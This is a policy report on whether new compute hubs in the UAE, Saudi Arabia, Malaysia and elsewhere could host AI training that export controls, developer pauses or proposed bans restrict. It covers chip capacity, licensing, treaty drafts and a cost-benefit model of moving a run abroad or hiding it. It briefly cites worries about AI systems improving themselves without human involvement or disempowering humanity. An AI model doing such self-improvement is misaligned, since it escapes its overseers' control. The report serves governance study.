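# Gulf States, Malaysia and Other New Compute Hubs as Possible Havens for Restricted AI Training

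## The hosts, the chips and the kinds of AI work that could be restricted

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and a few other countries are building very large data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). They offer land, electricity and often money. The chips come almost entirely from American designers, above all Nvidia, and many of the customers are foreign. In this report, a *host* is a country whose data centers mainly serve foreign companies or foreign demand.

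Some AI work has become harder to do in some places. The United States keeps its fastest chips from Chinese companies. Several members of Congress want a pause on training the most powerful models. Anthropic, a leading American developer, postponed one of its own training runs in November 2026. But data centers serve customers over a network, so a company that is barred from doing certain work in one country can consider renting machines in another. A host becomes a *haven* if someone can carry out restricted work there, at the needed scale and for long enough, without the restriction applying in practice.

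### What a training run takes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly shows the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights. Engineers measure this work in operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. People call the processing power *compute* and measure it in operations, chips or megawatts of electricity.

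Few places can host a frontier training run because finishing one in a few months takes tens of thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that training uses. In a big cluster, each chip averages perhaps 40 percent of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. California law treats a model as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of that size takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing it in ninety days requires some 32,000 H100s. With 1,000 of them, the run takes almost eight years.

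The chips also have to be close together. Each one handles part of the model or the data, and after every step they must all combine their updates before the next step can start, so one slow link leaves thousands of chips idle. Developers have begun to split training runs between sites connected by dedicated fiber, but each of those sites is itself very large.

Running a finished model, called inference, is much less demanding. One server or a few can answer a user's request, so an operator can spread the work over many cities. But the same chips do both jobs, and an operator can use a hall advertised for inference to train models if the network between its servers is fast enough. The distinction is also less clear because much of modern training consists of letting a model attempt problems and learn from the results, and most of that computation is inference.

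EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts one Saudi expansion at 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, or about 3 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. The chips are from newer generations and at least twice as fast as an H100, so together they could finish the 10²⁶ run in roughly two months.

### Export licenses and country groups

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and a Taiwanese company makes most of them. American law still applies to them because the US government claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge, ranks chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800. An H100 scores roughly 16,000, and any chip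 a developer would now choose for a large training run scores higher.

An export license is BIS's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer. BIS can attach conditions to a license and can revoke it. Whether a buyer needs one depends on where the chip is going and where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. BIS sorts destination countries into groups, including A:5 for close partners such as Britain and Japan, and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Most hosts belong to neither. In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips to more countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The extension did not cover Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in an embargoed country. Since July 2026 another rule has let certain named UAE companies and agencies receive chips without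 a license.

The conditions on a chip export license can be as important as the license itself. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a September 2024 approval for chips in a UAE facility operated by Microsoft, with limits on who could use them. Chavez expected later Gulf licenses to exclude Chinese technology and personnel, and to require usage logs, audits and American inspections. Such conditions still apply after a chip is delivered, but they less obviously control remote access, where a customer rents chips over a network and never receives any. BIS issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026.

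Chinese chips offer a way around all this in principle. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026), a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the Gulf states could still pursue their plans with Beijing's help, though by a longer and more complex route.

### The hosts and their main firms

The central company in the UAE is G42, a technology group that the state effectively controls. Its cloud arm, Core42, rents out compute. MGX, a fund that G42 and the state investor Mubadala launched in 2024, invests in AI infrastructure at home and abroad. Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 in 2024 and holds a board seat.

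Humain is a Saudi AI company that the crown prince launched in May 2025 under the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The oil company Aramco took a 49 percent share on November 1, 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, and the fund kept the other 51 percent. Humain builds its own models and also rents space to others. Of the 84 megawatts above, 50 are for an American customer, which The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name.

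Malaysia's data center boom has centered on Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. YTL, a Malaysian utilities and construction group, runs a data center park there with Nvidia hardware. Foreign tenants, including Chinese companies, rent much of the other capacity.

Singapore is short of land and power, and now matters more as a corporate base for regional operators than as a data center site. One of them, Megaspeed, is a big Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Indonesia has sites around Jakarta and on Batam, an island near Singapore, while Thailand has attracted both American and Chinese cloud companies. Brazil attracts data centers with its plentiful renewable electricity, and TikTok chose the northeastern state of Ceará for a large one. Qatar, a late entrant,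 set up a national AI company, Qai, at the end of 2025, along with a $20 billion joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield.

The company that owns a data center may not be the one that runs the machines in it. Chavez found four arrangements in the four Gulf deals he compared. At one end, Microsoft operates its own cloud in G42's data centers. At the other, he expected Humain to own and operate the entire system it was buying from Nvidia. A forbidden project would need whoever runs the machines to cooperate or fail to notice, so the Humain arrangement looks more promising for it.

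### Three kinds of restricted work

Restricted AI work is training or research that a law, an export control or a developer's own commitment forbids, or allows only under certain conditions, in some place. There are three kinds.

Export controls bar particular companies. They deny Chinese developers the best American chips but generally do not forbid them to train large models. This is the only one of the three kinds with a record of work moving abroad, since Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia.

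Developers can also pause their own training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Small-scale internal research continues, and the company may postpone the run again in January. Such a pause binds only the company that adopts it, but it applies wherever that company trains. Moving the run to chips in Abu Dhabi would not release Anthropic from a promise about its own model, and the weights would probably be harder to protect in someone else's data center.

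The third kind is a general ban, a law or treaty that forbids everyone from doing some types of training. As of early December 2026, no such ban seems to be in force anywhere that matters for frontier AI.

The AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Illinois place duties on developers, but none forbids a training run outright. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but this power covers sale, not training. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from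 January 1, 2027, with a shorter deadline for incident reports.

### The limits that people proposed in 2026

The bill closest to a general ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out its terms. Advanced AI would generally mean a system whose training used at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could change every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until the department had staff and safety rules in place. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as AI that surpasses people across most fields or could disempower humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

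On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,200 H100s running for ninety days. That is roughly an eighth of the number of chips in Humain's 84-megawatt expansion, and Humain's chips are faster. A lower compute threshold means more places could host a run that crosses it. The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, recognize this problem. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they want the United States to use international agreements and export controls to stop superintelligence "anywhere in the world."

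Other bills aim at finished systems. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, so a model still in training would fall outside it. A September Senate draft, described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

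The newest proposals concern automated AI research. They respond to the worry of *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own code, design and training, and goes on to build its successors without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay of November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for "speed limits" and rejects a full stop. Under the proposal, as described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would wait some 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Authorities could also halt internal training or use if a model posed unacceptable risks or fell short of the safety standard for its level of capability. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself.

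Critics think this is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that the waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that the offer is sincere. He notes that the one federal bill Anthropic has backed was an industry draft that would have narrowed the government's power to block models.

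A waiting period would also be hard to enforce across borders, because it restricts how a developer uses a model that already exists. The restricted work consists of running many copies of the model and testing the ideas they produce, often in experiments much smaller than a full training run. An inspector who looked only for clusters of 30,000 chips could miss it.

None of this is close to becoming law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) suggests that Congress may restrict chip exports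 further before the end of the year. The restrictions most likely to tighten in the next few months are therefore those that bar particular companies.

### What a haven would need

A haven would need six things at once: chips, power, skilled staff, money, a permissive government, and safety from being cut off.

Soliman argues that energy will be the true constraint on AI and that the Gulf's surplus gives it a decisive advantage. That may be right for the industry as a whole, but chips are the tighter constraint for a haven. A host can build its own power stations, but it depends on another government for nearly all its chips, and the restricted work would likely break that same government's rules.

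Money is the easiest of the six for the Gulf states. One of Humain's new loans, up to 1.1 billion riyals (about $290 million), supports the purchase and installation of chips for some 25 megawatts. At that rate, the 84-megawatt expansion would cost about $1 billion. Staff are harder to find. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have founded research universities, but few people anywhere have run a frontier training project, and most of them work for companies subject to American or Chinese law, so a tenant would probably have to bring its own staff.

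A government can permit restricted AI work by approving it or by not checking for it. Not checking takes less effort and is easier to deny, and it is possible as long as nobody in the country is required to ask what customers are computing.

The last requirement is enough uninterrupted time to finish the run, since a run that stops halfway may be worth little. BIS can revoke a license, an American cloud company can cut off a customer, and a missile can hit a data center. Soliman plays down the physical risk, arguing that operators can spread AI capacity over many sites and move work between them. That holds well for inference, but a training run that needs one very large cluster for three months is much harder to move.

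## The argument that limits on AI training would move it abroad

A common objection to limiting AI training is that the work will continue elsewhere. This can mean two things. The overtaking argument is that a rival outside the limit, usually a Chinese company, will carry on and take the lead. The relocation argument is that the restricted company will move its own work to a country without the limit. Only the relocation argument depends on a haven, since a Chinese developer can overtake American companies from China.

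The relocation argument runs as follows:

1. A country forbids a kind of training run, or makes it slow and expensive.
2. The run is still worth about as much as before. It may be worth more, because competitors who obey the limit will have nothing to match the resulting model.
3. Another country offers electricity, money and lighter rules.
4. The company moves the run there.
5. The world gets the same model a little later, and the limit has achieved little except to drive an industry away.

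Step 2 fails if the first country can keep the model out of its own market. Step 3 covers only some of the six things a haven needs, and omits chips, which are the hardest for a host to supply. Whether step 5 holds depends on the purpose of the limit. A limit that stops most runs and delays the rest still does some good if the aim is to slow the industry and give safety research time to catch up, but if the fear is that one system could cause a catastrophe, a single run that evades the limit may be enough to cause it.

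### Who makes the argument

Public opponents of a slowdown mostly argue that China would overtake the United States. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "the only one that is happy about it is China." Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, shares the worry about China but wants Washington and Beijing to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can be sure of keeping leading AI under human control.

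Smaller AI companies object on grounds of competition. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever has the strongest model today. He puts his institute about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not argue that a freeze would send work to the Gulf, and his objection seems to assume that his own institute would have to stop too.

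The fullest statement of the relocation argument comes from supporters of a ban who are trying to answer it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It concedes that member states could secretly move research to countries outside the agreement. It also worries that a few emigrating researchers could give an outside project a large boost, and that companies facing compliance costs would lobby their governments to stay out. Because the team holds that one reckless project could undo everyone else's caution, even a small amount of relocation is a serious problem for its proposal. The team discusses the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands as countries whose cooperation matters, and North Korea and Iran as precedents from nuclear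 history, but it does not discuss any Gulf or Southeast Asian host.

After the November midterm elections, AI stocks fell sharply, and some commentators said that investors were fleeing a coming regulatory crackdown. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, dispute this, pointing out that AI stocks were already falling before the vote because investors doubted that revenue would ever match the spending. In October, the research firm Gartner had estimated that infrastructure spending through 2030 would total $7 trillion, against $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Even if fear of regulation did drive investors away, that would not show that AI companies were moving abroad.

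When commentators mention the Gulf and Southeast Asia, they are usually discussing electricity and building permits. So few prominent commentators argue that a ban on training would push frontier training runs to Abu Dhabi or Johor, though the argument could still be correct.

### What treaty drafts do about countries that stay outside

The most detailed proposal is the same team's draft treaty, set out article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. A company that moved abroad with its staff and model weights would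 need less time than these rivals, because it would start from the frontier.

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Under the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁴ takes about 320 H100s for ninety days. Those chips would cost about $10 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, around $500,000 for sixteen. Any serious host could supply them, as could many private companies, so most of the draft deals with tracking chips.

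Member states would have to put every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility open to inspectors. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Customers in non-member countries could still rent chips inside member countries, but inspectors would monitor those chips, and Scher and colleagues add that members could also ban such rentals. Another article would forbid members from funding, hosting, supervising or equipping prohibited research. It is meant to cover work split across borders, such as when a company in one country hires an employee in a second who operates chips in a third.

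If all this failed and there was credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence in any country, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military action.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes giving countries that join access to the members' supervised computing clusters. Poorer members would get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs covered. Members could refuse to import AI services from countries that stay out. Researchers who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest.

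The chip provisions would severely restrict supply to the Gulf states and Malaysia, which depend on companies that already answer to the US government. But they would be slow to affect chips already installed. The team expects chips in countries outside the agreement to wear out and become obsolete, which takes years, while a large training run takes months. The team recognizes this gap and says it is vital that countries with very many advanced chips join. It expects their dependence on trade with the United States or China to persuade them. A government that later withdrew would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralize its large clusters.

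The United States seems unlikely to use sabotage against a host like the UAE. It would probably not want to destroy machines that American companies own or operate there, and it could order those companies to switch them off.

Host countries might care who runs the treaty system. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council starts with two members, the United States and China. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related draft from If Anyone Builds It, instead has a fifteen-seat council, with ten seats elected on a regional basis. Saudi Arabia or Malaysia could hope to win one, which might make joining easier to defend at home.

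Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a cap on training compute while some weaker states do not. He expects the signatories to press the other states to join, and thinks every state able to host frontier AI development would likely do so. He also plans for the case where an outsider acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data center. The signatories would then need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal.

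That calculation assumes that the outsider still has to build its data center. A host with finished data halls and working chips could start almost at once, and the signatories would have to wait through most of the notice period while the forbidden training run went ahead. Finke himself warns that construction times could shorten.

None of these texts is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say plainly that the political will does not yet exist.

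### When moving would pay

A simple calculation can represent a company's decision about whether to accept a host's offer. Let V be the value of the run to the company, C the extra cost of doing it abroad, and p the chance that somebody stops the run before it finishes. Let L be the company's further loss if that happens, such as fines, lost customers at home and chips it can no longer buy.

With probability 1 − p the run finishes and the company gains V. With probability p it gains nothing and loses L. It pays C either way. Moving therefore pays if

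(1 − p)V − pL > C.

Collecting the terms in p gives V − C > p(V + L), so the company moves only if the chance of being cut off is below

(V − C) / (V + L).

In an invented example, a training run is worth $10 billion and moving it abroad costs an extra $2 billion. Being caught and cut off forfeits the run's value and costs another $30 billion. The company breaks even at a 20 percent chance of being caught (8/40). At 10 percent, its expected gain is $9 billion and its expected loss is $3 billion. The remaining $6 billion exceeds the $2 billion cost of moving, so it moves. At 30 percent, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain even before the cost of moving, so it stays at home.

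The table below changes one invented figure at a time, in billions of dollars.

| Case | V | C | L | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 2 | 30 | 20% |
| The host pays the whole cost of moving | 10 | 0 | 30 | 25% |
| The company has twice as much to lose | 10 | 2 | 60 | 11% |
| Losing the home market halves the model's value | 5 | 2 | 30 | 9% |
| The company has nothing to lose | 10 | 2 | 0 | 80% |

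A host's subsidies make little difference here. Cheap power and free land lower C, but even a host that paid the entire bill would raise the break-even chance only from 20 to 25 percent. If the company had nothing to lose, the break-even chance would be 80 percent. For a company with a large business at home, the deterrent is mostly its ties to that market and to its chip suppliers. This result depends on L being large compared with V, which is plausible for the leading American developers but much less so for a new company set up to do one run.

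Criminal penalties for executives and the threat that a supplier will refuse chips for all of the company's other work both raise L. A ban on importing the finished model lowers V, even if nobody stops the run. Revocable export licenses raise p.

One episode suggests that an AI company's ties to its home country can be strong. According to Transformer's late-2024 article *Why AI companies are eyeing the Middle East*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed building data centers with the UAE, then turned to American sites when officials in Washington expressed concern about where vital technology was going. Those officials had no ban on training to enforce. This is one reported case, and OpenAI may have had other reasons.

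The length of a training run also affects how much monthly risk a company can accept. If the chance of being cut off is the same every month, a 20 percent total risk over a three-month run works out to about 7 percent a month. A company with fewer chips that needed nine months could accept only about 2.4 percent a month for the same total risk, so a host with fewer chips has to be much safer.

### What the calculation leaves out

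The rule compares moving with giving up the run, but a company can often wait instead. If it could delay the run until the limit ended and still make $6 billion, moving would have to be worth more than $6 billion, instead of more than zero. The break-even chance with the starting figures would then drop to 5 percent. Short limits give companies especially little reason to leave. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is shorter than the fastest construction time for a frontier data center, so only a company that could rent finished capacity would save any time. Under a permanent ban, a company cannot wait, so it has less reason to stay.

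This calculation applies less well to developers backed by a host government. G42 and Humain are already based in their host countries, so they would not have to leave their home market. They would still lose access to American chips, but a government can cover losses that would ruin a private company. It may also want a national model for prestige and accept a training run that never earns back its cost.

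The formula also values a gamble at its average outcome. A board that feared bankruptcy would stay at home even at chances well below the break-even figure.

A hidden run is harder to cut off, which lowers p. It also costs more, and V falls because the company cannot openly sell a model that it was not supposed to train. Hiding is easier at small scale. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centers of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A run of 10²⁶ operations, with its 32,000 H100s, would be well above that size, while a run at their own limit of 10²⁴ would be far below it. However, in a host country with many legitimate data centers, it is harder to learn what a large data center's customers are computing than to find the data center.

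### American building limits and the move to Malaysia

Analysts already expect one kind of displacement, in which American cloud companies may put data centers in Malaysia because building them in the United States has become harder.

CNA's *Where authorities are restricting data centres amid AI boom* (2026) reported in July that New York had put a one-year pause on new state permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. In August, Texas paused new projects until regulators had audited the existing ones. An energy consultant says in ITPro's *‘A handful of bad actors have done real damage here’* that the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals in one week of September. Electricity bills and water use drive much of the opposition.

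A federal bill would pause data center construction nationwide until Congress passes a law against AI's dangers. It had not become law when NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) described it after the midterms. The bill comes closest to linking construction limits with AI safety, since it would use the pause to force Congress to pass a safety law.

*AI infrastructure under scrutiny* (2026), an opinion column in Arab News, puts the value of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 at close to $200 billion. Moratoriums could delay as many as 45 percent of planned American data centers, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*.

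Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, think that big American cloud companies "planning to offshore" could turn to Malaysia. *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the country has a pipeline of 12.3 gigawatts of data centers with secured electricity supply. Since November 19, shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia have required an American license, but qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data center program in Malaysia the day after the elections. It must have planned most of the program before the vote, so the announcement is better evidence of existing interest in Malaysia than of an election effect.

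Kenanga's remark was conditional, and the firm covers the builders who would profit. Others expect most of the displaced projects to stay in the United States. Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, predicts that some states will lose investment to others and that AI will cost more as developers accept worse sites and longer waits for power. Stanislav Kazanov of the consulting firm Innowise told Sunnucks that companies will try friendlier states, federal land and campuses with their own power plants before they go abroad. He expects training data centers to be more likely to leave than those serving American users, which need to be nearby. He named Malaysia, India, Canada and Mexico as destinations.

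Another executive in the same article adds the Gulf, the Nordic countries and Eastern Europe, and calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus." The New Republic's *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* points to Latin America, for its cheap land, renewable power and friendly governments. If MacCarthy and Klaus are right about revenue, companies will cancel some of the delayed projects rather than move them abroad.

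A company that leaves because it cannot get a building permit is in a different position from one that leaves to avoid a ban on training. Building limits concern land, water and electricity bills, and they apply to a site whatever its chips compute. An American company that builds in Johor instead of Ohio breaks no American rule, and Washington exempts it from the new license. In the calculation above, the chance that Washington cuts the company off and the loss if it did are both close to zero, so the company moves whenever the data center is worth more than the extra cost.

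A ban on training could still apply to the company in Johor if Congress wrote it to bind American companies wherever they operate, or anyone using American chips. If the ban covered only runs on American soil, the company could avoid it by training in Johor. The building limits would already have led it to put halls, power and chips there, so the extra cost of moving a run would be small. But an American cloud company would be running those halls, and Congress could amend the law to cover them.

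## How much computing power the hosts have and plan

A company that wanted to move a training run abroad within a few months would need chips already running in the host country. Most published figures instead cover electricity that governments have approved, campuses that developers hope to fill by 2030, or data centers of every kind, which property firms count together. To judge a possible haven, it helps to separate capacity that is running from capacity that is under construction or only planned.

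### From megawatts to chips

Data centers are usually measured by their power in megawatts, but the figures can cover different things. A ministry may mean the most power a site could ever draw, and an owner may include the cooling system. The useful figure for training is *IT power*, the power supplied to the computing hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates it for 99 large AI data centers, using satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Total power is 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

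The number of chips a site can run is its IT power divided by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server. In Dubai, the telecoms company du runs a 5.1-megawatt cluster of around 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026). That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Humain's October order needs more power per chip, according to The National's figures. Fourteen megawatts will supply about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, at 2.3 kilowatts each, and 70 megawatts will supply about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips, at 3.3 kilowatts each. At those rates, 100 megawatts supports roughly 43,000 B300s or 30,000 Vera Rubin chips.

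Chip counts can mislead too, because a Vera Rubin chip does far more work than a B300. Epoch AI therefore converts chip counts to *H100-equivalents*, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. It compares the chips' maximum speeds on 8-bit numbers, according to the notes in *Largest AI Data Center*. It estimates that a megawatt of recent Nvidia hardware provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents, and its projections imply about 2,200 per megawatt for the chips that will arrive in Abu Dhabi in 2027.

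These conversions work only if the building contains AI chips. An ordinary cloud data center mostly holds general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run websites, store files and handle payments but are of little use for training. Tom's Hardware, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips at a site from its power consumption.

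### Regional counts for the Middle East

The Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt of data center capacity running, 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 gigawatts planned. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, took these figures from Forbes, which got them from the property firm JLL. JLL's *AI boom redraws Europe's data centre map as power access overtakes location* puts Europe's five main markets (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin) at 3.8 gigawatts running, 1.4 under construction and 2 planned. The Middle East has about a quarter as much capacity running as those markets and six times as much planned.

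Middle East AI News' *Middle East data centre growth to outstrip global markets* reports an estimate by the property consultancy Knight Frank of 1.2 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to JLL's. Knight Frank expected 2.2 gigawatts during 2026, assuming the first phases of several huge campuses switched on. Khaleej Times' *AI infrastructure boom drives Data Center World's Middle East debut* (2026) cites the research firm Omdia as saying that the region added 1 gigawatt in 2025 alone and is growing at nearly 25 percent a year. Those figures imply a regional total of roughly 4 or 5 gigawatts, so Omdia must be counting many facilities that JLL and Knight Frank leave out. An older Gulf Data Centre Association figure, cited by PwC, supports the lower counts. It put the Gulf at 648 megawatts in 2024, with construction that would bring the total to nearly 1 gigawatt.

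About 15 percent of the pipeline is under construction, according to JLL. In October, *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026), from the trade publication MEED, which follows Gulf construction, described the pipeline as "still almost entirely at the design stage." None of these regional totals separates AI clusters from ordinary cloud centers.

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually reach 5 gigawatts, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. That data center became Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies.

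Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full five-gigawatt campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. He puts the consumption of all the country's data centers in 2025 at about 3 terawatt-hours, an average of about 340 megawatts. The campus would use nearly fifteen times as much if it ran at full power around the clock.

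Only the first 200 megawatts are close to running, and their start date has slipped. A June 2026 table by the events company Informa Connect listed the third quarter of 2026, but by September Khazna, the G42 data center company building them, was promising the fourth quarter, according to Prensa Libre's *Medio Oriente mantiene su apuesta por los centros de datos*. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first phase as "almost finished."

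Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put running capacity at zero on November 23 and projected 200 megawatts for December. The evidence for that projection is thin. Epoch AI's latest detailed image of the site dates from November 2025, when two buildings were partly complete. Epoch AI estimated the finishing date by comparing the site with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, and that data center is more than a year late. Even a finished building might not have working chips, so the 200 megawatts still count as under construction.

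The remaining 800 megawatts are more speculative. The November 2025 image showed no clear sign of further buildings. Epoch AI's estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt assumes that eight more 100-megawatt buildings have been under construction since then, with staggered starts.

The layout of the other 4 gigawatts is undecided. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE is replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites because of the threat from Iran. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) adds that the plan is not final. Spreading out the capacity would make it harder to destroy but less useful for a single training run.

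The UAE has AI clusters running today, but on a much smaller scale. Besides its 5.1-megawatt cluster, du operates one of about 13 megawatts with B300 chips. At Humain's ratio of power to chips, the larger cluster would hold about 5,600 chips, or 14,000 H100-equivalents. In Dubai, du also plans to build an AI park of up to 1 gigawatt over five years.

### Saudi Arabia

Humain's targets have grown faster than its known chip supply. Informa Connect's June table still listed a target of 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, but the company now wants 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. EnterpriseAM reports a target of 1.7 gigawatts for 2027.

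Nvidia's first delivery under its 2025 agreement with Humain was to be 18,000 chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. At 2.3 kilowatts each, they would need about 42 megawatts. The October 2026 order adds up to 84 megawatts, of which only the 14 megawatts of B300s begin to arrive this year. The other 70 megawatts, of Vera Rubin chips, are due from mid-2027 but still depend on final agreements. Together the two orders come to about 126 megawatts, or 7 percent of the 2027 target. Humain's sites could hold more than this, because other companies may bring their own chips, but the total is a better guide than the target to what Humain itself could offer a customer next year.

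Humain's new loans show a similar gap. One is for 25 megawatts of chips, while another, according to Arab News, is for substations and grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt.

Humain and a partner, DataVolt, have begun work on 100 megawatts at Oxagon, an industrial site on the Red Sea. The first phase there is to reach 360 megawatts, and tenants would get the first capacity in late 2027. Humain had also planned sites of about 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam for the second quarter of 2026, and it said in September that its program was on schedule. An announcement that a site has opened would still not show how many chips it holds.

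If the Vera Rubin chips perform as Epoch AI's Abu Dhabi projections imply, the 84 megawatts would provide around 170,000 H100-equivalents. The American customer will use 50 megawatts and Humain's own cloud service will use the other 34, in two installments, so the chips will not form one machine.

### Malaysia

Malaysia has the largest planned capacity of any host and probably the most AI hardware already running. The figures for planned capacity come from the government. The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar* reported on November 4 that the country had approved 117 data centers, 55 of which were operating. If operators finish all 117, their maximum demand would be about 23.5 gigawatts. Projects with secured electricity total 12.3 gigawatts, about half of that, and industry estimates put running capacity at only about 1.4 gigawatts,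 or 6 percent of the maximum.

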